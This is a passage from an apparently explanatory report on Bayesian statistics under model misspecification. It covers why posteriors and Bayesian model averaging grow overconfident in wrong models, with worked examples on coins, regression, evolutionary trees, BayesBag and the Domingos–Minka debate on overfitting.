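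Parameters can show the same pattern. Let the inputs be −3, −1, 1 and 3 in equal numbers, and fit a straight line with noise variance 1 to data whose true mean is a straight line. The outer inputs have the most influence on the slope. If the noise variance is 1.5 at the outer inputs and 0.5 at the inner ones, the real variance of the fitted slope is 1.4 times the posterior variance, and the 95% interval for the slope covers 90%. If the two noise variances are swapped, the ratio is 0.6 and the coverage is 99%. In both cases the interval for the intercept covers 95%, because the intercept depends on the average noise variance, which the model specifies correctly. Rescaling the whole posterior by one factor to correct the slope interval would therefore make the intercept interval wrong. This is an instance of Jewson's point that a single $\lambda$ cannot in general match the sandwich covariance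 for every parameter.

*Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* (2012) also used unequal noise as the test case in a small simulation. Adding accurate prior information and averaging over a nuisance parameter (one the analyst needs but isn't interested in) both improved the accuracy and calibration of intervals for a regression coefficient.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

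In the examples so far, the family could represent the true mean. Now suppose that each input $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1 and that the observation is $x^2$ plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. The analyst fits a straight line and learns the noise variance. The least-wrong line is flat with a height of 1/3, and the fitted noise variance approaches 0.099 instead of the true 0.01, because the model treats the curve's variation around that line as noise.

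After 1,000 observations, the 95% posterior interval for the height of the line at $x=0$ runs from about 0.31 to 0.35. The true height there is 0, more than thirty posterior standard deviations away. After 100,000 observations, the interval is ten times narrower and still centred near 1/3. The University of Edinburgh lecture slides *Model mismatch* show the same behaviour and describe the posterior as "very certain despite blatant misfit". The posterior can be this narrow even when every line fits badly because it gives only the plausibility of each line relative to other lines.

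The 95% forecast interval is again roughly the right width on average. It runs from about −0.28 to 0.95 at every input and covers about 96% of new observations overall, but practically all of them in the middle and only about 31% at the two ends. Misfit in the mean also makes $H$ and $V$ differ. The line fits worst at the ends, where observations have the most influence on the slope, so the actual variance of the fitted slope is about 1.5 times the posterior variance. As a result, the 95% interval for the slope covers the least-wrong value, zero, only about 89% of the time.

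Changing $\lambda$ would barely help, since with this much data any moderate $\lambda$ gives a posterior close to the same flat line. Adding an $x^2$ term lowers the loss by about 1.15 per observation on both old and new data, so the posterior underfits compared with one from that larger family.

### What a probability over false models means

In the coin example, the analyst who allowed only 0.3 and 0.6 as the chance of heads ended with a posterior probability of 0.9987 on 0.6, a false value. If that analyst knows that neither value is right, 0.9987 cannot be the probability that the chance of heads is 0.6.

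The posterior probability of 0.6 is also not the probability that 0.6 is the less wrong of the two values. The value 0.6 is less wrong for every coin whose real chance of heads exceeds 0.447. Updating a belief that the coin is one of these requires the probability of the data averaged over all of them, but Bayes' rule used the probability of the data for a chance of exactly 0.6. Someone who starts with a flat prior over every chance from 0 to 1 gives a prior probability of 55% to 0.6 being less wrong, and after 50 heads in 100 tosses should raise it to about 86%. The posterior over the two false values made the evidence look far stronger than it was.

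Even a correct probability about the least-wrong parameter might not be useful. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask when a Bayesian decision-maker should care about this parameter. They assume that the quantity of interest, such as the average effect of a treatment, exists apart from the model, and that the decision-maker sees the exact distribution of the data, so there is no sampling error. Their least-wrong parameter minimises a weighted squared distance between the model and the data, so it need not be the one that minimises KL divergence. They ask whether the decision-maker's beliefs about the real quantity then concentrate around this parameter.

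A small example shows what they found. A government wants to set a subsidy equal to the average benefit $\theta$ of a treatment. Two methods, with no sampling error, put the benefit at 2 and at 4, so at least one method is wrong. With equal weights, the squared distance is

$$(2-\theta)^2+(4-\theta)^2=2+2(\theta-3)^2,$$

and the least-wrong value is 3. Suppose the government has no prior preference among values of $\theta$ and believes that the two methods' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 0.1. Its 95% interval for the benefit then runs from 2.86 to 3.14, although errors that small could hardly have produced a disagreement of 2. If it instead believes that the errors follow a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution, which allows for occasional huge errors, its interval runs from about 0 to 6, however small the typical error.

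Andrews and colleagues showed that beliefs concentrate around the least-wrong value only under priors that treat misspecification as negligible, and that the result fails after small changes to such priors. For it to hold, the decision-maker must keep believing that the misspecification is as small as possible even when it is clear from the data that the model is badly wrong. Andrews and colleagues also constructed intervals for the real quantity that are centred on the least-wrong value and widen in proportion to the model's remaining misfit. These intervals have the right coverage on average under every prior in the class they studied.

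Walker (2013), in *Bayesian inference with misspecified models*, defends Bayes' rule by starting from forecasts instead of parameters. If a forecaster sets the probability that the next toss is heads to (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2), the sequence heads, heads, tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and heads, tails, heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. Under this formula, the order of the tosses never affects the probability of a sequence. Bruno de Finetti proved that any system of forecasts with this symmetry, for an endless sequence, is equivalent to updating a prior over a parameter by Bayes' rule. In this case the prior is flat. A forecaster can therefore use Bayes' rule to predict the next toss without believing that the coin has a fixed chance of heads.

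De Blasi, in *Discussion on article “Bayesian inference with misspecified models” by Stephen G. Walker*, sees the advantage of this view as its weaker assumptions about the data-generating process. However, symmetry makes the forecasts consistent with one another without making them good. For example, the analyst who did not know that a clerk had written each toss five times makes perfectly symmetric forecasts for the entries, but they are badly overconfident.

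Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, update a prior without a model of the data. They define the parameter as the value with the smallest expected loss, under whatever loss function suits the purpose. Their posterior solves the same trade-off between misfit and distance from the prior that yields Bayes' rule, with the chosen loss in place of log loss. They proved that the distance must be the KL divergence if updating on two batches of data in turn is to give the same posterior as updating on both together. The posterior is then the prior times $e^{-\text{loss}}$, rescaled to integrate to one. Because losses add up over the data, the factors for the two batches multiply.

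This approach lets the analyst choose which quantity to learn. For the faulty sensor, the loss $|y-\theta|$ leads the posterior to the median, 0.01, instead of the mean of 1. The approach is less helpful for deciding how certain the posterior should be. Multiplying a loss by ten leaves the best parameter unchanged but makes the posterior variance ten times smaller, and the loss itself does not determine the right scale. The three assumed variances in the normal-mean example are three scales for the same squared-error loss, and their intervals cover 46%, 95% and nearly 100%. According to *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018), analysts must calibrate the weight of the loss against the prior for the result to keep its meaning as a probability. Jewson likewise warns that the framework does not guarantee meaningful uncertainty.

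In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi recommend model checking. An analyst fits the model, simulates data sets from the posterior predictive distribution and compares them with the real data. If they differ in a way that matters, the analyst changes the model and repeats the process. The analyst can reject a model this way without having a better one. Gelman and Shalizi regard this check as non-Bayesian, since Bayes' rule only compares members of the family with one another.

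Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that analysts need the check, because the posterior shows only which parameter values are less bad than the others, but he disagrees about how to finish it. He fitted a straight line to 50 points he had generated from a curve with heavy-tailed noise. The plot seemed to bend upwards, so he measured the bend by comparing the two end points with the two middle points. The measure averaged 7.5 for the original data, but 11.6% of the data sets simulated from the fitted line gave a larger value than the original data, so the check did not reject the line. He then added a squared term and heavier tails to the model. The 95% interval for the squared term's coefficient ran from 0.20 to 0.26, clear evidence of a curve.

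His measure of the bend used only four of the 50 points, so another measure might well have rejected the line. Kruschke objects that analysts can keep trying measures until they get the answer they want, and he recommends fitting an expanded model instead. But he acknowledges that his expanded model had the same form as the one that generated the data. With real data the expanded family will usually be wrong too, so his advice leads to a better model whose posterior raises the same question of interpretation.

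Some statisticians doubt that the question has a general answer. In their view, a conventional Bayesian analysis is usually meaningless when the model is seriously misspecified, unless the analyst also has a well-specified model to give it meaning. That second model may cover only a summary of the data, such as the median of the sensor's readings. It may be one trusted part of a larger model, if the analyst limits the influence of the doubtful parts. Or it may be a rich reference model that the analyst trusts and approximates with something simpler. For the curved data, the analyst could fit a flexible curve and report the straight line whose forecasts are closest to the curve's. The posterior probabilities would then describe uncertainty about the curve, and the line would be only a convenient summary.

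## Why does Bayesian model averaging grow certain of one wrong model?

Bayes' rule gives posterior probabilities to models just as it does to parameter values. Bayesian model averaging uses these probabilities as weights to combine the forecasts of several candidate models, so that an analyst doesn't have to rely on a single model that may be wrong. With enough data, though, nearly all the weight often goes to one model, and which one can depend on chance.

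### How the weights arise

Suppose each model $M_k$ has a parameter $\theta_k$ with its own prior. The marginal likelihood of the model is the probability of the data, averaged over that prior:

$$p(D\mid M_k)=\int p(D\mid\theta_k,M_k)\,p(\theta_k\mid M_k)\,d\theta_k.$$

The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, and multiplying the prior odds of two models by it gives their posterior odds. The weights and the averaged forecast are

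$$p(M_k\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid M_k)\,p(M_k)}{\sum_j p(D\mid M_j)\,p(M_j)},\qquad p(\tilde y\mid D)=\sum_k p(M_k\mid D)\,p(\tilde y\mid D,M_k).$$

For example, the sequence heads, heads, tails has probability 1/8 for a fair coin and 1/12 for a coin with a flat prior on its chance of heads. The Bayes factor is 1.5 in favour of the fair coin, so with equal prior probabilities the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 under the fair-coin model and 0.6 under the flat-prior model, so the averaged forecast is 0.54.

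Philip Dawid and Jorma Rissanen both noticed in 1984 that the negative logarithm of a model's marginal likelihood equals its total log loss when it forecasts each observation from the earlier ones, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) describe in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. In the example, the flat-prior model forecasts the three results with probabilities 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, for a total loss of 2.485. The fair coin's total loss is 2.079, and the difference, 0.405, is the logarithm of 1.5.

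The weights therefore depend on the total difference in loss, not the average difference. If one model's loss is 0.01 lower per observation than another's, few analysts would care which one made the forecast, but over 1,000 observations that difference gives odds of 22,000 to 1 in favor of the model with the lower loss.

Such odds make sense if one of the candidates generated all the data. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024), in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*, point out that Bayesian model averaging assumes this. As data accumulate, the weights collapse onto one model except in a few special cases, and averaging becomes model selection.

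### Two wrong coins

Grünwald and van Ommen illustrate the trouble with two models of a coin, one with a chance of heads of 0.2 and the other of 0.8, when the coin is in fact fair. Neither model has a free parameter, so the marginal likelihood is simply the likelihood. If $S$ of $n$ tosses land heads and the models start with equal probability, the posterior odds of 0.8 against 0.2 are

$$\frac{0.8^{S}\,0.2^{\,n-S}}{0.2^{S}\,0.8^{\,n-S}}=4^{\,2S-n}.$$

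The two models are equally wrong, each with an expected log loss of 0.916 per toss. An even mixture of them gives heads its true probability of 1/2 and has an expected loss of 0.693. Yet 55 heads in 100 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin, gives odds of about a million to one in favor of the 0.8 model. After 100 tosses, one model has more than 99% of the probability in about 76% of datasets, which are those where the number of heads is not 49, 50 or 51. Each model is favored equally often.

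| Tosses seen | Datasets in which one model has over 99% | Expected log loss of the averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.693 |
| 10 | 34% | 0.836 |
| 100 | 76% | 0.889 |
| 1,000 | 92% | 0.907 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 0.913 |

The averaged forecast is perfect before the first toss, and on average the data make it worse. Bayesian model averaging also overfits in the sense defined earlier. With 55 heads in 100 tosses, the training loss averaged over the models is 0.847 under the posterior weights and 0.916 under equal weights. On new tosses, the posterior's forecast has a loss of 0.916, compared with 0.693 for the equally weighted forecast.

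More data do not help, because the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk. Each head adds $\ln 4=1.386$ to it and each tail subtracts the same amount. With a fair coin, the two steps are equally likely, so the walk has no tendency to go either way. Its typical distance from zero grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$. This distance is 13.9 after 100 tosses, which means odds of a million to one, and 139 after 10,000.

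The difference in loss per toss shrinks over the same period, from about 0.139 to 0.0139, as it should for two equally bad models. But the weights depend on the total difference, which keeps growing. If the tossing continued, the weights would at some point switch from near-certainty in 0.8 to near-certainty in 0.2, and would keep switching back and forth indefinitely.

These odds again compare the two models only with each other. If the chance of heads had to be either 0.2 or 0.8, then 55 heads in 100 flips would be overwhelming evidence for 0.8, even though that result is more than six standard deviations below the 80 heads expected under 0.8.

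Grünwald and van Ommen note that the problem disappears if the model allows every chance of heads from 0.2 to 0.8, because the posterior can then settle at 1/2. They add that filling the gaps this way is not enough for regression models with many predictors. Alternatively, stacking keeps both wrong models and chooses their weights to improve the combined forecast.

If one model is less wrong than the other, the random walk drifts towards it. The drift grows in proportion to $n$ and the scatter only to $\sqrt n$, so the less wrong model eventually wins. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, 0.8 is the less wrong value, but the odds still do not favour it in about 10% of datasets of 50 tosses. That almost never happens if the coin's chance of heads really is 0.8.

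### Evolutionary trees

Biologists met this problem when inferring evolutionary trees, which show the order in which species split from their common ancestors. Each possible tree, together with assumptions about how DNA changes, is a model of the DNA sequences of living species. Yang and Zhu (2018) investigated why Bayesian analyses so often make one tree look certain. They report in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that the first Bayesian analysis of evolutionary trees gave a tree of five great apes a posterior probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA positions. Certainty became so common that biologists now often report a probability only if it is below 100%. Yet the favoured tree can change depending on which species are included, or on whether the analysis uses DNA or the proteins it encodes, and conflicting trees cannot all be correct.

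Yang and Zhu asked what happens to posterior probabilities in very large datasets when two models are equally right or equally wrong. They found three possible outcomes:

- "Good": the probability of each model approaches a sensible value between 0 and 1. This requires models that are identical or overlap. If a coin is fair and the models allow chances of heads from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0 to 1, with flat priors, the probability of the narrower model approaches 5/6, because its prior density at 1/2 is five times as high.
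- "Bad": the probability varies from one dataset to another over the whole range, however large the datasets. This happens when the models do not overlap but their best members make the same forecasts.
- "Ugly": the probability approaches 1 in some datasets and 0 in others. This happens when the models are equally wrong and their best members make different forecasts, as with the two coins.

The "bad" case arises, for example, when a weighing scale has no bias, but one model assumes a negative bias and the other a positive one. Suppose the measurement errors have variance 1 and the analyst assumes variance $v$. In large samples, the posterior probability of a negative bias is $\Phi(Z/\sqrt v)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $Z$ is a standard normal variable that differs between datasets. With the correct $v=1$, this probability is uniformly distributed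 between 0 and 1, so one of the models gets a posterior probability above 99% in 2% of datasets. This happens in 44% of datasets with $v=1/9$ and practically never with $v=9$. Understating the noise therefore exaggerates the evidence for one model over the other, just as it exaggerates the evidence about parameters.

Yang and Zhu's "ugly" example with normal data shows that chance can determine whether forecasts are underconfident or overconfident. The data have variance 1, one model assumes variance 4 and the other 0.387, and both estimate the mean from the data. The two models have the same KL divergence from the true distribution, 0.318. In about half of very large datasets, the posterior settles on the model with the larger variance, and practically every new observation falls inside the 95% forecast intervals. In the other half, it settles on the model with the smaller variance, and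 the intervals cover only 78% of new observations.

To test their theory on trees, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species that all split at the same moment, with some DNA positions changing faster than others. Their analysis assumed equal rates and compared the three trees in which the species split in pairs, all of them wrong. The share of datasets in which one tree had more than 99% of the probability rose from 8% for the shortest sequences to 97% for the longest.

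Their more realistic simulation kept the wrong assumption about rates but included the true tree among the candidates, with a very short branch separating the two pairs of species. With enough data, the true tree gets the most probability, but over a long interval before that, more data make the results worse. A wrong tree had more than 99% of the probability in 3.8% of datasets with 1,000 DNA positions, 16.6% with 10,000, 9.7% with 100,000, and none with a million.

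Biologists have also suspected that the extreme probabilities arise because neighbouring DNA positions do not change independently, so the analysis counts the same information more than once. Yang and Zhu reply that this should affect genes more than the DNA between them, but the DNA between genes tends to produce more extreme probabilities. Polarisation also occurred in their simulations, where positions were independent, so it does not require dependence, though dependence may add to it in real data.

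On real sequences, Bayesian posterior probabilities can be higher than bootstrap support. The bootstrap creates new datasets by drawing observations from the original with replacement, and the support for a group of species is the share of these datasets in which the best-fitting tree contains that group. Mar, Harlow and Ragan (2005), in *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data*, found that posterior probabilities reached 100% for groups with bootstrap support of around 80%. This comparison alone cannot show which number is closer to the truth, because biologists still disagree about how to interpret bootstrap support.

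Yang and Zhu leave open whether the posterior is at fault, since a defender of Bayes' rule can blame the analyst for leaving the true model off the list. Some biologists have proposed adding a tree in which all the species split at once, the equivalent of adding a fair coin in the coin example. This works if the assumptions about DNA change are right. In the first simulation the assumption about rates is wrong, and under it the three paired trees fit slightly better than the tree that generated the data, so adding that tree would not help in large datasets. Biologists may also find such a tree implausible, and the results depend heavily on its prior probability. Decades of work have not produced a true model of DNA change that could be added.

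### What makes the certainty worse

Two equally wrong models can produce mild odds or enormous ones. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, calculated how much the log Bayes factor varies from dataset to dataset for a pair of linear regression models that assume the same noise variance $v$. If the true noise variance is 1 and the prior on the coefficients is weak, their result simplifies to

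$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln B_{12})\approx\frac{1}{v^2}\Big(d^2+\frac f2\Big).$$

Here $d^2$ is the squared difference between the two models' best approximations to the true mean, summed over all observations, and $f$ is the number of parameters the models do not share. The variance is large when the models' best approximations differ greatly, when each model has many parameters that the other lacks, or when both assume too little noise.

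Suppose the true mean is $(x_1+x_2)/2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal predictors, and one model uses only $x_1$ and the other only $x_2$. With 100 observations, $d^2$ is about 50 and $f$ is 2, so if $v=1$, the log Bayes factor has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 7.1. One model then has over 99% of the probability in about half of datasets, although the two predictors matter equally. If $v=0.1$, every log Bayes factor is multiplied by ten, and this happens in about 95% of datasets. The smaller $v$ makes the analyst more certain without changing which model comes out ahead.

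The formula does not include the models' distance from the truth, but that distance matters indirectly, since two models can differ greatly only if at least one of them is far from the truth. Oelrich and colleagues conclude that comparing a small set of very different models is riskiest. Comparing models that share most of their predictors, or that form a continuous family, is safer.

Oelrich and colleagues also examined two published analyses. In one, the economists Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters compared a model of the US economy with eight restricted versions of it. One restricted version had a posterior probability of 0.99, but Smets and Wouters continued their article with the original model, whose posterior probability was 0.01. Oelrich's team created 1,000 new datasets by resampling blocks of consecutive observations. In 35% of these datasets, a single model had more than 99% of the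 probability, but the winner varied among five models.

The other analysis used brain scans to find where sound enters a network of three speech regions, and gave one region a probability of 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects, a noticeable share of the new datasets gave conclusive evidence for a different region. Their formula covers only linear regression, so it does not prove what caused the instability in these more complex models. But the resampling shows that the published probabilities of 0.99 and 1.00 greatly overstated how firmly the data identified one model.

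### Averaging over resampled datasets

If the winner changes from one resampled dataset to the next, the analyst can average the posterior probabilities over all of them. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, developed this method, which they call BayesBag. The analyst draws $m$ observations with replacement from the $n$ in the data, computes the posterior probability of each model, repeats this $B$ times and takes the average:

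$$p_{\text{bag}}(M_k\mid D)\approx\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}p(M_k\mid D_b).$$

In the two-coin example, 55 heads in 100 tosses gave odds of a million to one for 0.8. A resampled dataset of 100 tosses has 55 heads on average, but quite often fewer than 50, and then the posterior favours 0.2. Averaging the posterior over the resampled datasets gives 0.8 a probability of 0.84, which lowers the expected log loss of the next forecast from 0.916 to 0.784. If each resampled dataset has only 32 tosses, the probability is 0.71 and the loss is 0.726.

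Huggins and Miller proved that this holds generally for two equally wrong models with different forecasts. As the sample grows, the ordinary posterior probability of either model goes to 0 or 1. If $m=n$, the bagged probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and if $m$ grows more slowly than $n$ (but faster than $\sqrt n$), it approaches 1/2. Setting $m=n$ thus changes Yang and Zhu's "ugly" outcome to the "bad" one, and the smaller $m$ changes it to the "good" one.

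Huggins and Miller also tested BayesBag on the DNA of 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, using five models of how sequences change. For each model they found the smallest set of trees with 99% of the posterior probability and measured how much these sets overlapped. With ordinary posteriors, the simplest model had an overlap of at most 0.2% with any other. With BayesBag, every pair overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%. Sets can also overlap because a method spreads probability over many trees, so they checked the bagged posteriors against the two trees that the most flexible DNA model supported. For four of the five models, the bagged posterior gave those two trees substantial probability.

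BayesBag needs about 100 posteriors instead of one, although the analyst can compute them in parallel. It is also too cautious when one of the models is right. If the chance of heads is 0.8 and 8 of 10 tosses land heads, the ordinary posterior gives the true model a probability of 0.9998 and BayesBag with $m=n$ gives it 0.975. Smaller resampled datasets protect better against wrong models but make the method even more cautious. Huggins and Miller suggest $m=n^{0.95}$ by default and $m=n^{0.75}$ when the models are clearly wrong and data are plentiful. Their theory assumes independent observations, so it doesn't cover time series such as the Smets–Wouters data.

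Bagging can also be applied to the parameters of a single model. *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2019) reports that the bagged posterior forecasts more accurately than the ordinary posterior when misspecification is significant, and does as well or better when the model is correct.

### When the average is not certain enough

Averaging forecasts can also cause underconfidence. A probability forecast is calibrated if events it rates 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is never calibrated.

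Suppose the chance of rain is 0.9 if two independent signs both point to rain, 0.5 if only one does, and 0.1 if neither does. Each sign points to rain half the time. A forecaster who sees only one sign should forecast 0.7 if it points to rain and 0.3 if it doesn't, and these forecasts are calibrated. If two forecasters each see a different sign, the equal average of their forecasts is 0.7 when both signs point to rain, but it then rains 90% of the time, because the average doesn't fully combine the evidence from the two signs. The average still has a lower expected log loss (0.567) than either forecaster (0.611), though someone who saw both signs could achieve 0.509.

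The general reason is short. Write $Y$ for the outcome (1 or 0) and $p_i$ for the forecasts. For a calibrated forecast, the covariance of $Y$ and $p_i$ equals the variance of $p_i$. For the average $\bar p=\sum_i w_ip_i$, therefore,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\bar p)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)>\mathrm{Var}(\bar p),$$

because averaging distinct forecasts with the same mean reduces their variance. If the average were calibrated, the two sides would be equal. Since the left side is larger, the real frequencies vary more than the averaged forecasts do. In the rain example, the covariance is 0.04 and the variance 0.02, so frequencies move away from 1/2 twice as far as the forecasts. Ranjan and Gneiting recommend correcting the average with a fitted curve that pushes it towards 0 or 1.

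The theorem does not apply to the two coins, because a constant forecast of 0.8 for a fair coin is not calibrated. The equally weighted average happens to be exactly right there. The theorem also does not imply that Bayesian model averaging is underconfident when one candidate is true and the priors are correct, because the false candidates are then not calibrated. In that case, the average is the right forecast given what the analyst knows.

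The theorem does matter when each model is wrong only because it leaves something out. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites Stephen Hora's proof of the same result for forecasts of continuous quantities, and the two regression models with one predictor each are an example. If they learn the noise variance from plenty of data, each estimates it as 1.25, which correctly includes the effect of the predictor it lacks, so both are calibrated. Their equal average has an expected squared error of 1.125 but an average stated variance of 1.375, so it is underconfident. If Bayesian model averaging puts all its weight on one of the models, the forecast is calibrated, but its expected squared error rises to 1.25.

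## How can Bayesian averaging overfit?

Averaging over models often protects a forecast from overfitting. For example, averaging over a flat prior kept the forecast after a single head from ruling out tails. Some researchers took this protection to be general. *When Efficient Model Averaging Out-Performs Boosting and Bagging* (2006) cites the computer scientist Wray Buntine for the claim that Bayesian averaging prevents overfitting. In *Why Averaging Classifiers Can Protect Against Overfitting*, Freund et al. averaged all the classifiers (rules that assign each case to a class) in a family, with weights that fall exponentially as training error rises. The average gave much more stable predictions than the single classifier with the fewest training errors.

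These arguments compare averaging with picking one model. Averaging can still do worse than other ways of combining the same models, and when the model family is wrong, it can forecast worse than a simple model in that family.

### Rule sets and their weights

*Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem* (Domingos, 2000) compared Bayesian model averaging with two cruder methods, bagging and partitioning, on rule sets, which are lists of if-then rules for classifying cases. Bagging learns a rule set from each of many resampled copies of the data and lets them vote equally. Partitioning splits the data into parts and learns from each. Bayesian averaging had consistently higher error rates than either method. After investigating further, Domingos attributed this to a marked tendency to overfit.

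His explanation was that a rule set's likelihood, and therefore its weight, falls exponentially with the number of training errors. Suppose an analyst assumes that each rule set is wrong on any case with probability 0.2, and that one rule set makes 190 errors on 1,000 training cases while another makes 200. Each extra error multiplies the likelihood by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, so the first rule set gets $4^{10}$ times the weight of the second, about a million to one. But if the two rule sets are equally good and disagree on 200 cases, chance produces a gap of ten or more errors in about half of datasets.

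Averaging with such weights is nearly the same as choosing the rule set with the fewest training errors. The more candidates an analyst includes, the more likely it is that the chosen one did well by chance. Bagging avoids this problem because it gives every rule set an equal vote.

*When Efficient Model Averaging Out-Performs Boosting and Bagging*, however, reports cases where an approximate form of Bayesian averaging beat both bagging and boosting, which trains models in turn and concentrates each one on the cases that earlier ones got wrong. Domingos's result is therefore evidence that averaging can overfit, but it doesn't show how often.

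### Minka's reply

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, found the result unsurprising. Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one candidate model generated all the data, and its weights express only uncertainty about which one. Minka therefore calls it "soft model selection".

He illustrated this with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and each of the three candidate models uses only one circle. An equal vote among the models classifies every point correctly. But Bayesian averaging shifts its weight to the model with the topmost circle, which fits slightly better because the circles are not quite symmetrical. As the training set grows, Bayesian averaging becomes less accurate on test data.

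The effect also appears in log loss. Suppose each circle is wrong on 20% of points and the analyst assumes that error rate. Since the equal vote is always right, no two circles are wrong on the same point. An equally weighted forecast gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 where all three agree and 0.6 where one dissents. Its expected loss is 0.396, compared with 0.500 for a single circle. The posterior still moves towards the single circle, because that lowers the members' average loss on the training data, so it overfits in the strict sense.

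Minka adds that even if the error rates were 20% and 19.99%, all the weight would eventually go to the better model. In an example like the circles, though, it takes about 40 million points for the better model's expected lead to equal the chance variation in that lead. Long before then, the weight will usually have settled on one of the two models by luck, as it did with the two equally wrong coins.

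Minka does not dispute Domingos's error rates. He suggests that this kind of mismatch "may be to blame" for them, but he did not rerun the experiments to check. He also grants that Bayesian averaging can get worse with more data when no single candidate model generated the data, which is usually the case with real data. He defends the method by arguing that the analyst asked the wrong question. He notes that Domingos (1997) had already shown that combining models works because it enlarges the set of available models, not because it approximates a Bayesian average.

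Minka's remedy is to apply Bayes' rule to weighted combinations of the candidates. In the circles example, the posterior then converges to the equal vote because that combination is exactly right. If no combination were exactly right, the enlarged family would also be misspecified, and the posterior could go wrong again.

### Half the points exactly on the line

In Minka's example, no single candidate classifies the points correctly. Grünwald and van Ommen built a regression problem in which the model family contains the true mean, but the posterior still overfits.

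For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On tails, they drew up to 100 predictors, or covariates, from standard normal distributions. The response was 0.1 times the sum of the first four covariates, plus normal noise with variance 1/20. On heads, they set all the covariates and the response to exactly zero. They called these points easy because the response exactly equals its true mean.

The analyst averages over nested linear models. Model $M_p$ uses the first $p$ covariates, where $p$ runs from 0 to 50 in one version of the experiment and to 100 in the other. The priors are standard, and the prior on $p$ favours small models but falls slowly. The models' only wrong assumption is that the noise has the same variance at every point. The analyst infers this variance from the data within each model. The least-wrong parameter has the four correct coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40,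 the average of 0 and 1/20. It gives the best squared-error forecasts in the family, and its noise variance equals their average squared error.

For comparison, Grünwald and van Ommen repeated the experiment with no easy points and a noise variance of 1/40 everywhere, which makes the model correct. They ran each experiment 30 times and averaged the results.

When the model was correct, Bayesian averaging worked very well, and raising the maximum number of covariates from 50 to 100 made almost no difference. When the model was wrong, averaging favoured models with many useless covariates. Until there were about 100 data points, its expected squared error was about three times that of the least-wrong parameter. Its forecasts were also overconfident, implying smaller errors than it made. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data to do so with 100 covariates than with 50.

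The easy points, which contain no error, cause the overfitting. In a simpler version of the experiment, the true mean is zero everywhere and the models are polynomials in a single input. A Bayesian fit to 100 points, about half of them easy, swung well away from zero. When Grünwald and van Ommen fitted only the noisy points, the result was close to flat, so discarding about half the data improved the fit.

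They varied the experiment in many ways:

- Giving every model size the same prior probability made no visible difference.
- The failure persisted with uniform covariates and with polynomials in place of normal covariates.
- When the easy points had a small variance of their own, the failure was smaller but still present.
- One published prior that adapts to the size of the model worked quite well until they increased the share of easy points.
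- Averaging also worked when they fixed the noise variance well above its least-wrong value.

The failure is not specific to Bayesian methods. AIC and BIC, two formulas that penalise a model for its number of parameters, also had severe problems with these data, and so did several forms of cross-validation.

### Why the easy points favour large models

The marginal likelihoods show how points that fit perfectly can lead to overfitting. Let $X$ be the table of covariates, with one row for each of the $n$ points, and let $y$ be the responses. If the intercept and some small constants from the prior are left out, the log marginal likelihood of a model is

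$$\text{constant}-\underbrace{\tfrac12\ln\det\!\big(I+XX^{\top}\big)}_{\text{penalty}}-\tfrac n2\ln\!\Big(y^{\top}\big(I+XX^{\top}\big)^{-1}y\Big).$$

The penalty grows with the number of covariates, because a model with more covariates has a prior that covers more possible datasets. The last term favors models that leave little of $y$ unexplained.

An easy point adds a row of zeros to $X$ and a zero to $y$. This changes neither the determinant nor the product inside the second logarithm, but it raises $n$. If half of the points are easy, $n$ is twice the number of noisy points, and the reward for explaining the noisy points doubles. Writing down each toss five times, as the clerk did, had a similar effect.

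Suppose the true mean is zero everywhere, so that every covariate is useless. The table compares a model that uses all the covariates with a model that uses none. The larger model wins when its reward exceeds its penalty. The figures are rough averages in natural logarithms.

| Points (half easy) | Covariates | Penalty | Reward, all points | Reward, noisy points only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 50 |
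| 200 | 50 | 110 | 70 | 35 |
| 200 | 100 | 190 | 230 | 120 |

With 100 points, the model with 50 useless covariates usually beats the empty model, and its expected squared error is about four times the lowest possible. It would clearly lose without the easy points. With 200 points it loses even with them, but a model with 100 useless covariates now wins. A model is dangerous when it has about as many covariates as there are noisy points, because it can then fit nearly all the noise. Raising the limit on the number of covariates therefore delays recovery. With no limit, some model would always be large enough to fit the noise, and the same arithmetic suggests that averaging would never recover.

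Grünwald and van Ommen also fitted a single model with all 50 covariates and used empirical Bayes to set the width of the prior on the coefficients, choosing the width that gave the data the highest marginal likelihood. This was the best method when the noise assumption was correct but failed when the assumption was wrong, as one would expect if the easy points distort the marginal likelihood.

A single model with a fixed-width prior also failed on the data with easy points, partly because the prior is too wide for the 46 coefficients that are really zero. In that model, the ordinary posterior was not the best method even when the noise assumption was correct.

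### How an average can beat the best model in it

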